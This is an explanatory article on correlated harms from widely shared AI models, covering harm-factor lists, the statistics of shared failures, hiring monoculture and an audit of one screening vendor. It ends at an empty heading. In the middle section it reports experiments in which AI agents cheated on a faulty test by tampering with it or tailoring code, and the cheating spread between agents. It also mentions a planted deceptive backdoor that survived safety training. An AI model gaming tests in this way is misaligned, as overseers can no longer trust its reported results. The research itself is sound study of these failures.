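# Correlated harms from general-purpose AI: shared bias, shared failures and loss of public trust

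## The list of harm factors and where it comes from

Correlated harms from general-purpose AI are harms that appear in many places at once, or that fall on the same people repeatedly, because many organisations rely on one AI model or on models that behave alike. Suppose a model reads the date 03/04 as 4 March when the writer meant 3 April. If one clinic uses the model, some of its patients get the wrong appointment. If a thousand organisations use it, including a patient's clinic, their insurer and the court where they have a hearing, all of them misread the same dates in the same way. The patient can then no longer catch the mistake by comparing one office's records with another's, because the records agree.

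Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have published a list of "harm factors" for AI developers to watch for. These are features of an AI system or its use that make a severe impact more likely. The list appears in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), or the Berkeley Profile for short. The list includes damage to public trust and two kinds of correlated failure, of fairness and of reliability. Failures are correlated when they happen together, or affect the same people, more often than they would if each deployment (one use of a model by one organisation or in one product) failed independently.

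### One model, many deployments

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can put to many uses and build into many products. Large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written instructions, are the best-known kind. "Foundation model" means much the same thing. A narrow system, by contrast, does one job, such as recognising voices.

People may use such a model directly, by typing questions into the developer's own chatbot. A company may also connect its software to the model through a programming interface, so that customers use the model without seeing its name. The company may instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as past insurance claims. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download, alter and run the model.

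The route affects how easily anyone can repair a fault. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can correct the fault for every customer. It can't do this once it has released the weights because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, it has no way to shut down the systems that others build on them. Further training may not remove a fault either. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic planted deceptive behaviour in language models and then could not remove it with standard safety training. A planted fault is a special case, and safety training differs from the fine-tuning that an insurer might do, but the result is a reason not to assume that an adapted model is free of the original's faults.

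In the Profile, Barrett and colleagues divide AI systems into a few large general-purpose models, the products built on them, and many small stand-alone systems. They treat the large models' position beneath so many products as a source of risk in itself. Counts of chatbot users leave out some of the people who depend on these models, such as someone who never opens a chatbot but whose insurer uses a model to process claims.

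### From a cybersecurity scale to a list for AI

The list grew out of a rating scale for computer security in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012. An assessor imagines a "threat event", such as an attack on a network or a fire in a data centre, and rates its impact on an organisation, individuals or the nation at one of five levels.

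| Level | Score | Expected effect of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | Several severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 80–95 | A severe or catastrophic effect: the organisation can no longer perform a primary function, takes a major financial loss, or people die |
| Moderate | 21–79 | A serious effect: primary functions continue but work much less well, or people suffer significant harm that does not threaten life |
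| Low | 5–20 | A limited effect, with minor damage, loss or harm |
| Very low | 0–4 | A negligible effect |

The assessor rates one event at a time. This works better for a fire than for a model that treats a million people slightly badly, because each of those million decisions would score low on its own. The assessor then combines impact with likelihood, and in NIST's table an event with very high impact and very low likelihood is a low risk.

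Both points came up again ten years later, when NIST was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Nitzberg, Nonnecke and Wong, all at Berkeley, told the agency that its first draft did not sufficiently cover AI risks, "especially systemic and societal risks". The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked NIST to recognise that unlikely problems with small or medium consequences for one person can add up to large problems for society once an AI system runs at scale. It also proposed a typology of such risks and wanted testers to look for each kind separately and in combination.

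Several Berkeley researchers then wrote guidance they thought NIST might lack the resources to write. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) kept the five levels of the 2012 scale almost word for word. Under "high" they added four factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. The first was the potential for correlated robustness failures across high-stakes fields. The others were broad systemic impacts, with correlated bias as the example; a wide range of high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one; and goals that developers have specified badly. The researchers also told assessors not to concentrate on the most likely scenarios, and not to drop a scenario because nobody can yet measure its probability.

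For its class of systemic impacts, the 2022 paper uses five kinds of risk from the Future of Life Institute's typology. The institute had asked NIST to publish examples of each kind, but the paper gives only definitions.

| Kind of risk | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | Small harms add up over time to a major one | A billing assistant overcharges each household by a few pence a month for years |
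| Accrued | A high-impact event is unlikely in the short term but becomes a substantial probability in the medium term | A control system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous error each month; over ten years the chance is about 11 per cent |
| Correlation | Harm emerges from correlated decisions or actions across many users or copies of a system, though tests of the system did not reveal it | Every bank's screening model misreads the same type of payslip, and people with that payslip cannot borrow anywhere |
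| Latent | Harm is absent or slight at release and appears when conditions, uses or capabilities change | A medical triage model works well until a new disease arrives |
| Compounding | Harm appears only in combination with another problem or an unexpected condition | A faulty alarm filter does no damage until the backup sensor also breaks |

Barrett and colleagues note that these kinds overlap. The institute had also listed a sixth, adversarial risk, in which someone deliberately searches for inputs that make a system fail. The 2022 paper mentions it in a footnote, which adds that it can also be a correlation risk. For example, when many deployments share a model, an attacker who finds one such input can try it on all of them.

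The definition of correlation risk includes a warning that tests can miss the harm. A unit test checks one component by itself, and an accuracy test averages results over many cases. A model can have 98 per cent accuracy whether its errors are scattered across the population or fall on the same people at every organisation that uses it.

### The three factors in Map 5.1

NIST released the first full version of its framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). Under Map 5.1, an organisation documents how likely and how large each impact of its AI system might be. The Berkeley Profile supplements the framework with guidance for general-purpose models, and its guidance on Map 5.1 contains the list of harm factors.

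Bias is a systematic tendency to treat some people worse than others without good reason, unlike error that falls on people at random. The first factor in Map 5.1 is correlated bias that affects large numbers of people, or a large fraction of a group or of a society. Barrett and colleagues list systemic discrimination, exclusion and violence as possible results. The 2022 paper mentioned only large numbers of people and a large fraction of a society's population. Adding groups widens the factor to include a bias that shuts out most members of a small minority, even if the total number of people is modest.

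A robustness failure is a breakdown in performance when inputs or conditions differ from those a system's makers built and tested it for. For example, a camera system that was never tested in snow may fail when it snows. The Profile's wording covers correlated robustness failures "across multiple high-stakes application domains such as critical infrastructure". Read strictly, this would exclude a shared fault that stopped the scheduling software in every hospital in a country and affected nothing else, because the failure, though correlated and very serious, would stay within one domain. The 2022 wording did not include "multiple", and it named essential services alongside infrastructure.

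Societal trust is people's willingness to rely on institutions, on sources of information and on one another. It joined the list later than the other two factors. In 2022 Barrett and colleagues told assessors to look for impacts on democratic institutions, but did not count such impacts among the added factors. Slides by Barrett (2023) that previewed the Profile included the factor by September 2023. Map 5.1 groups trust with democratic processes and describes how large-scale manipulation of the public with false, AI-generated images and text could damage them.

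That route involves a manipulator, and the wording on trust, unlike the wording on bias and robustness, does not mention correlation. Trust and correlation are connected because, when many people take news or advice from the same few models, a mistake can reach all of them without anyone intending it.

The other factors in Map 5.1 are high-impact misuse, badly specified or wrongly generalised goals, the ability to cause physical harm directly, disruption of jobs and the economy, the ability to manipulate or deceive people, self-improvement, models that keep adapting after release, systems that pursue goals through their own actions, and situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. According to Barrett and colleagues, impact would typically be greater where more of these factors are present, particularly where they might interact or compound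 unpredictably. This seems reasonable, but it is a judgement, and the factors have no weights, so Map 5.1 gives no way to decide whether three mild factors are worse than one extreme one. According to a footnote, a future version may include a scoring system.

### What kind of document the Profile is

The Profile is voluntary guidance from a university research centre, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, although its title includes the word "standards". Its main audience is the developers of the largest models. This focus makes some sense for correlated harms, because a single hospital or bank sees only its own deployment, while the developer is better placed to notice a fault that many customers share. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to check for correlated failures before major decisions on whether to build or release a model, and they include this check in the minimum expectations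 for anyone who adopts the Profile.

No law requires developers to adopt this guidance, but it can still have some force. According to the 2022 paper, insurers or courts may expect a developer to show reasonable use of NIST's framework as evidence of due care. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, members of the Berkeley team argued for making such standards mandatory for developers and giving regulators the authority and resources to enforce them.

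The individual factors have little evidence behind them. Barrett and colleagues attach a few citations to each one but do not estimate how often it leads to severe harm. For correlated bias, they quote a warning that people can exploit the biases in algorithms "as a weapon at scale". That warning concerns deliberate abuse, so it is weak evidence about a thousand employers making the same unfair choice by accident. For correlated robustness failures, they cite works from 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used. The factors may still be correct, but the list is better read as a set of hypotheses about where severe harm might come from than as a summary of harm already observed.

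There is also little evidence that organisations use the guidance. The Berkeley team tested it on models that companies had already released, which shows whether the steps are workable but not whether they prevent harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the Profile in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but the entry, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*, has no use cases from organisations that have applied it. It also carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. The lack of use cases is only weak evidence that organisations aren't using the guidance, since a company could follow it without telling the OECD.

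Version 1.1, from January 2025, appears to be the latest. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, an announcement from CITRIS, a Berkeley-affiliated institute, described it as the first annual update, but no second seems to have followed by December 2026. The same centre published a separate profile in February 2026 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade news site, reported the profile's contents in detail.

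All three concerns recur in the agent profile in a different form. On bias, the profile covers discrimination that grows through feedback loops. On reliability, it covers errors that one agent produces and other agents reuse, and malicious prompts that spread between agents like a computer worm. On trust and democracy, the nearest item is the use of agents for coordinated influence campaigns and personalised manipulation on a large scale.

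The reused errors and the spreading prompts are cases of contagion, in which a failure passes from one system to the next. The misread date has a common cause. The clinic, the insurer and the court all fail because they share a model, and they would fail even if they never exchanged a message. One safeguard that PPC Land lists from the agent profile is to keep traffic between agents separate from other digital traffic, so that failures do not spread. That could stop a worm, but it would not fix a fault the agents already share.

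## Why correlated failures can do more harm than isolated ones

Organisations that share a model tend to fail together. Failing together doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes extreme outcomes far more likely. Harm also often grows faster than the number of failures, because repair crews run out, the alternatives to a failed service have failed too, or the same people suffer each time. Most objections to this argument dispute the claim that harm grows faster than failures.

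### How shared models make failures coincide

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on the same input. Models that organisations train separately can also fail together if they learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a small group of qualified people who happen to be missing from a training set. Every model that learns from it may reject them, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified people.

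Suppose the group makes up one person in a thousand, and a lender trains its model on data from a thousand people drawn at random. The chance that the data include nobody from the group is about 37 per cent. If five lenders each collect their own data, the chance that all five miss the group is 0.37 to the fifth power, or about 0.7 per cent. If all five buy the same data, the chance is still 37 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that repeating the training on the same data generally can't remove a blind spot of this kind, so the lenders need more data.

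The market for general-purpose models is concentrated enough for correlated failures to matter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, reports that three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. An error may still get through at one company and not at another, because customers use different versions of a model, write different instructions for it and add their own checks. Researchers therefore have to measure how far shared components lead to shared failures rather than infer it from market share, and the answer may vary with the kind of error.

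Decisions made without AI are also correlated to some extent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that human recruiters share prejudices, such as tending to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with a non-native accent. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, may therefore increase an existing correlation.

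### The same average, but much worse bad years

Suppose a thousand organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of an AI failure in any year, and repair crews can handle 50 failures at once. If the failures are independent, there are 10 in an average year, and usually between 4 and 16. The chance of more than 50 is less than one in a billion billion, so the crews will almost certainly be able to handle them all.

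Now suppose all 1,000 organisations use one model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a fault in it stops them all. The average is still 10 failures a year. But in 99 years out of 100 none of them fail, and in the remaining year all 1,000 fail and 950 go unrepaired. This is a long-run average of 9.5 unrepaired failures a year, compared with practically none when failures are independent.

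Most real cases lie somewhere in between, and a standard formula covers them. Count each organisation as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so that the mean of these numbers is the share of organisations that fail. The variance of this share, a measure of how much it swings from year to year, is

Var(mean) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of organisations and σ² is the variance for a single organisation, which in the example is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The symbol ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the outcomes of two organisations. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N².

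The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as N grows, because unrelated bad luck averages out. The term ρσ² does not contain N, so adding organisations cannot reduce it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls this second term a floor and applies the formula to simulated markets in which language models trade.

With a thousand organisations and ρ = 0, the variance is about 0.00001. With ρ = 0.1 it is about 0.001, or 101 times as much. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, rises from about 3 organisations to about 32. Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect among a thousand organisations because they form 499,500 pairs that can fail together. Among ten organisations, it would less than double the variance.

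Variance alone doesn't determine how often the crews are overwhelmed. The table includes two ways of reaching ρ = 0.1. In one, a rare fault hits everybody about once in a thousand years, and all other failures are independent. In the other, everyone's failure probability rises and falls together, so most years are very good and a few are bad.

| How the failures are related | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 50 in a year | Average unrepaired a year |
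|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 10 | 3.1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| A rare fault that hits everyone (ρ = 0.1) | 10 | 31.6 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Good and bad years for everyone (ρ = 0.1) | 10 | 31.6 | 6% | 3.7 |
| One cause of all failures (ρ = 1) | 10 | 99.5 | 1% | 9.5 |

The bad-years row assumes the failure probability follows a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. It has the same average and correlation as the row above it, but the chance of exceeding the crews' capacity is about sixty times higher. So measuring only the correlation between two models' errors is not enough to know how often to expect a disaster.

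### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

A thousand failures at once can be worse than a thousand spread over a century, partly because only so many can be repaired at a time. More generally, the spread of outcomes affects expected harm whenever each additional failure does more damage than the one before. For instance, if harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the average harm per year would be 110 units for the independent organisations and 10,000 for those whose failures share a single cause.

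Correlated failures can also remove alternatives. A hospital whose scheduling system breaks down can send patients to its neighbour, unless the neighbour's system has broken down for the same reason. Reactions to a failure can also add to the harm. Trout and colleagues describe a hypothetical worst case in which an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage erases several trillion dollars of economic output, because insurers suddenly withdraw cover and businesses can't operate without it. Their precedent is the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

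Correlated failures can also concentrate harm on the same people. Cohen and colleagues write that applying to several firms that share a model is more like having a single try. Suppose five employers each reject half of the same 3,200 applicants. If their decisions are independent, each applicant has a (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of being rejected by all five, so about 100 people are shut out completely. If all five use one model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is 1 in 2, and 1,600 people are shut out. The employers issue 8,000 rejections in both cases.

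One more rejection does little harm to an applicant who has other offers, but being rejected everywhere can leave someone without an income. An inspector who visits only one of the five employers will find a rejection rate of 50 per cent whether or not the employers all reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier research, most of which took the employer's point of view even though whether someone has a job depends on the cumulative decisions of many employers.

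### Common cause and contagion

So far, all the joint failures have had a common cause, such as one faulty model or one incomplete dataset, and none has spread by contagion. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on both kinds of failure among 20,111 AI agents, where an agent is one session of a model that submitted work.

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass them all. The instructions told agents to report any task they couldn't complete, and not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by tampering or tailoring its code, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

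Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record, which listed the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and labelled it as accepted or rejected. The record was empty in the first round, so agents had nothing to copy, but 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received the sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of team agents with an empty record, 4 out of 68 cheated. The sentence was a common cause because it reached every agent directly, without any agent needing to see another's work.

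In the later rounds, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because a problem on which one agent has already cheated may be one where cheating is easy. Vaid therefore planted records containing different numbers of accepted cheats. The results show that contagion also depends on which model the agents share. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 17 to 58 per cent for a related model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat.

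Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. Not all of this cheating was copied. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and in a separate experiment 14 per cent cheated after seeing only six honest teammates fail.

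Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the record had already marked it as accepted. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds.

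The experiments were narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The cheating also stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The habit did carry over within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. It largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

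*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a fleet of agents built on one general-purpose AI model, combining contagion between agents with a fault in the model they share. An operator can contain contagion by dividing the fleet into segments or by adding agents that the same exploit can't affect. But the shared model creates a minimum loss in the worst cases, which can be lowered only by preventing the fault or depending less on one model. Nagaraj and Lee work for the US Federal Reserve system but don't write on its behalf. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how large the minimum loss is in practice.

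### Where the argument is weaker

If harms simply add up, correlation doesn't change the expected total. Suppose every failure costs £1,000, whatever happens elsewhere. The thousand organisations then lose an average of £10,000 a year whether their failures are independent or have one shared cause. With the shared cause, they lose nothing in most years and £1 million in one year out of a hundred. A government might be indifferent between the two, but an insurer with reserves of £100,000 could not be, because it couldn't cover a £1 million loss. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models.

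A shared fault may also be easier to repair. The example with the repair crews assumed that every organisation needs its own crew, but when the developer runs the model for all of them, one repair is enough. Suppose that repair takes a day, while each isolated failure takes three days to fix. Isolated failures then cause an average of 30 days of lost service a year across all organisations (10 failures of three days each), while the shared fault causes an average of only 10 (1,000 organisations losing one day each, with a 1 per cent chance a year). This advantage disappears if the developer releases the model's weights and each organisation runs its own copy.

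A fault has to be noticed before it can be fixed, and Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when every outcome depends on one algorithm's ranking than when it emerges from many interacting algorithms. They give no data on this, and how easy detection is probably depends on the fault. A crash at a thousand organisations is hard to miss, but a slight bias is easy to miss, especially if every employer has it, because there is then no unbiased employer to compare them with.

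A shared model may also be more accurate. If it halves the chance of failure to 0.5 per cent, the average falls from 10 failures a year to 5, and additive harm halves. But an average of 4.75 failures a year still go unrepaired, compared with practically none for a thousand less accurate systems that fail independently. The extent to which greater accuracy can compensate for correlation therefore depends on how steeply harm rises with the number of failures.

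### How firms can each gain and all lose

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a more accurate shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall, even if nothing breaks down. In the paper's basic model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm ranks them using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

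An invented example illustrates the result. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each firm's recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first half the time, independently of the other recruiter. The algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time. When a recruiter or the algorithm doesn't rank the outstanding candidate first, it places them far down the list.

| Firm 1 uses | Firm 2 uses | Firm 1's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Firm 2's chance | Chance that one of them does |
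|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Recruiter | Algorithm | 32.5% | 52.5% | 85% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

A firm improves its own chances by using the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. Switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises the firm's chance from 37.5 to 52.5 per cent if the competitor has a recruiter, and from 32.5 to 35 per cent if the competitor has the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and end up at 35 per cent each. They would each have had 37.5 per cent with two recruiters, because two recruiters make separate attempts to spot the candidate, while a shared algorithm makes only one.

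This happens only when the algorithm's accuracy is within a certain range. If the algorithm found the candidate 80 per cent of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it. If it found the candidate 60 per cent of the time, a firm whose competitor used it would do better to keep its recruiter.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off than human recruiters would. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on a list must be better on average than the second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate method. These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking but not all, and in one well-known model sharing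 an algorithm makes no difference.

The losses they calculate are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's hire is worth 0.551 on average with the algorithm and 0.552 with human recruiters, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example with two firms and three candidates, the loss is about 4 per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that when each firm chooses in its own interest, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of methods, however many firms and sources of advice there are.

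Losing half is still a lot, but that is the worst case. The more important limitation is that the guarantee requires each method to be, roughly, more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The result is least reassuring about correlated bias, because a biased algorithm may break this condition for members of the group it underrates. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as violations get worse and disappears if they are unlimited.

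### Who gains and who loses when jobs are limited

The example with five employers assumed that each accepts half of its applicants, however many turn the offer down. Employers with a fixed number of posts would instead keep making offers until the posts were filled. If one model gives half the applicants five offers each, those applicants can take only one job each, so the employers have to go further down their lists. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that with fixed numbers of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. The jump from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2 therefore fits decisions without a quota better, such as fraud checks, where clearing one person doesn't take a place from another.

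When firms share a hiring algorithm, it changes who gets the jobs. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a large market in which every applicant has a true value that all firms would like to know, but each firm sees only an estimate with a random error. Under monoculture, firms share an algorithm, so an applicant has the same error at every firm. Under "polyculture", each firm makes its own assessment, with a new error each time. The market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have.

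In the model, all firms end up with the same cutoff score. An applicant gets a job if their only score (under monoculture) or their highest score (under polyculture) is above the cutoff. Polyculture gives applicants several attempts at the same number of jobs, so the cutoff has to be higher.

If very large errors are rare, firms do worse under monoculture, where they all use the same score for each applicant, than when each firm scores applicants separately. With separate scores, an applicant's best score out of many is a good guide to their true value, so with enough firms, almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants. A single shared score contains the same amount of error however many firms use it.

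Applicants who succeed under monoculture can take the job they like best, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all of them. Weaker applicants with a lucky score also gain, but strong applicants with an unlucky score lose because they get no second assessment. People who can submit only a few applications are less disadvantaged than under polyculture, where each additional application is another chance of a high score. Peng and Garg note that their results do not address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias.

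Firms can also lose the advantage of making separate assessments. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) consider errors with a long tail, meaning that enormous misjudgements are not especially rare. As the number of firms grows, almost every applicant is wildly overrated by at least one firm, and jobs go to people practically at random. So whether separate assessments help firms depends on the kind of errors real employers make, which can't be determined from the theory.

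A shared algorithm doesn't have to throw information away, either. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan averaged all the firms' separate assessments into one shared score. The averaged score produced slightly better hires than separate decisions did, and an ordinary shared algorithm produced the worst. They doubt that collecting so many assessments in one place would be practical.

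They find the objection that monoculture discourages experiment stronger. If a shared platform ranks a good candidate low after a few unlucky results, no employer tries them out, and the platform never gets the evidence needed to correct the ranking. An early mistake can then keep hurting the same person, even when the number of jobs is fixed. In their simulations, separate groups that learned only from their own experience identified the better of two options more often than one group that pooled everything.

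Whole groups can lose out in a similar way. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, consider colleges that each rank applicants fairly, in the sense that every group appears at every level of the ranking in proportion to its share of applicants. The groups differ only in how closely a student's scores at different colleges agree. When one group's scores become more correlated, more students in all groups get into their first choice, but more students in that group get in nowhere. A student in that group who scores badly at one college is more likely than a similar student in another group to score badly at the next. Castera and colleagues prove this for two colleges, and for larger numbers if the colleges are sufficiently alike. An audit of any single college would miss the disadvantage, because detecting it requires following the same applicants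 across colleges.

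## One vendor's hiring algorithms at 156 employers

Each employer has records only of its own applicants, but a company that screens for many employers can track the same people across them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana, Kathleen Creel, Dan Jurafsky and Percy Liang, uses the records of one such company, pymetrics. The paper is the first study of one vendor's algorithmic decisions about real applicants to many employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask for the removal of confidential information but could not block publication.

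The records cover December 2018 to December 2022. In that time, 3,372,132 people submitted 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Most positions were white-collar, in fields such as finance and technology, but labouring and warehouse jobs drew about an eighth of the applications.

### How the screening worked

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. The vendor stored the results and reused them if the applicant sought another position within 330 days. Someone who applied to five of its clients in six months therefore played the shared games only once, and a poor performance could count against them in all five applications.

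For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups. The employer chose at least 50 current employees in the role, and their game results served as examples of the first group. Random profiles from the pymetrics database served as examples of the second. The classifier thus learned to tell a firm's existing staff from other people, which is not the same as telling good workers from bad ones. Some positions shared a classifier, so 555 classifiers covered the 1,746 positions.

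The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average, 41.8 per cent of applications scored below 0.5, which meant "do not recommend".

Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, although they did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. This assumption is probably right most of the time, because each position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read. It would be less reliable for smaller pools, where earlier research found that recruiters shortlist between 18 and 31 per cent of people in the bottom half of a ranking.

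### The four-fifths test, pooled and by position

The 1978 US guidance on employment discrimination includes a check called the four-fifths rule. An assessor divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Adverse impact means the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation but does not prove that anyone broke the law, because an employer may be able to show that the job requires the selection method.

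Across all pymetrics positions combined, the algorithms recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Pooled figures that pymetrics researchers had published earlier also passed.

The guidance, however, applies to one job at a time, and pooling results across jobs can hide large gaps. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a warehouse job, and as many of each apply for a finance job. The warehouse model recommends 700 of the Black applicants and 600 of the white ones. The finance model recommends 350 of the Black applicants and 550 of the white ones. Across both jobs, the recommendation rates are 52.5 per cent for Black applicants and 57.5 per cent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.91. For the finance job alone, the ratio is 0.64, well below four fifths.

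The significance test guards against gaps that arise by chance in small samples. With selection rates s₁ and s₂, group sizes n₁ and n₂, and p for the selection rate of the two groups combined, the test statistic is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

A gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60 per cent) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, the overall rate p is 0.55 and z is 2.46, so the position shows adverse impact. With the same two rates but only 80 white and 40 Black applicants, z is 1.56 and the position passes.

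Bommasani and colleagues ran this test on every position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them | Extra recommendations at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
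| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

The last column shows how many more recommendations each group would have received if, in the positions with adverse impact, the algorithms had recommended its members at the same rate as the most selected group. The combined total for Black and Asian applicants is about 40,800.

Running hundreds of tests produces some false alarms, so the researchers applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 per cent. Without it, 136 positions, or 17.6 per cent of those tested, would show adverse impact against Black applicants.

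In the flagged positions, the gap between Black applicants and the most selected group averaged 29 percentage points (the 11,513 extra recommendations divided by the 39,986 applications that Black people sent to these positions). For Asian applicants, the average gap was 25 points. Spread over all applications from Black people, the shortfall is 7.45 points, more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants. The remaining positions must have offset some of the shortfall, either because Black applicants did relatively well there or because they more often applied where pass rates were high.

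The flagged positions also drew an average of 488 applications each from Black people, compared with an average of at most 200 across all tested positions. The test partly explains this, since a gap that is statistically significant in a large position can go unflagged in a small one. The 10.62 per cent figure therefore probably understates how many positions had a ratio below 0.8, while the 25.87 per cent figure is a better guide to how many applications such gaps affected.

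Gender on its own made much less difference. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. But 44 per cent of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the equivalent figure for Black men was 35 per cent. The tests for race and gender combined compare each group with the most selected group, so they are stricter than the tests for race alone.

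### Where the gaps might come from

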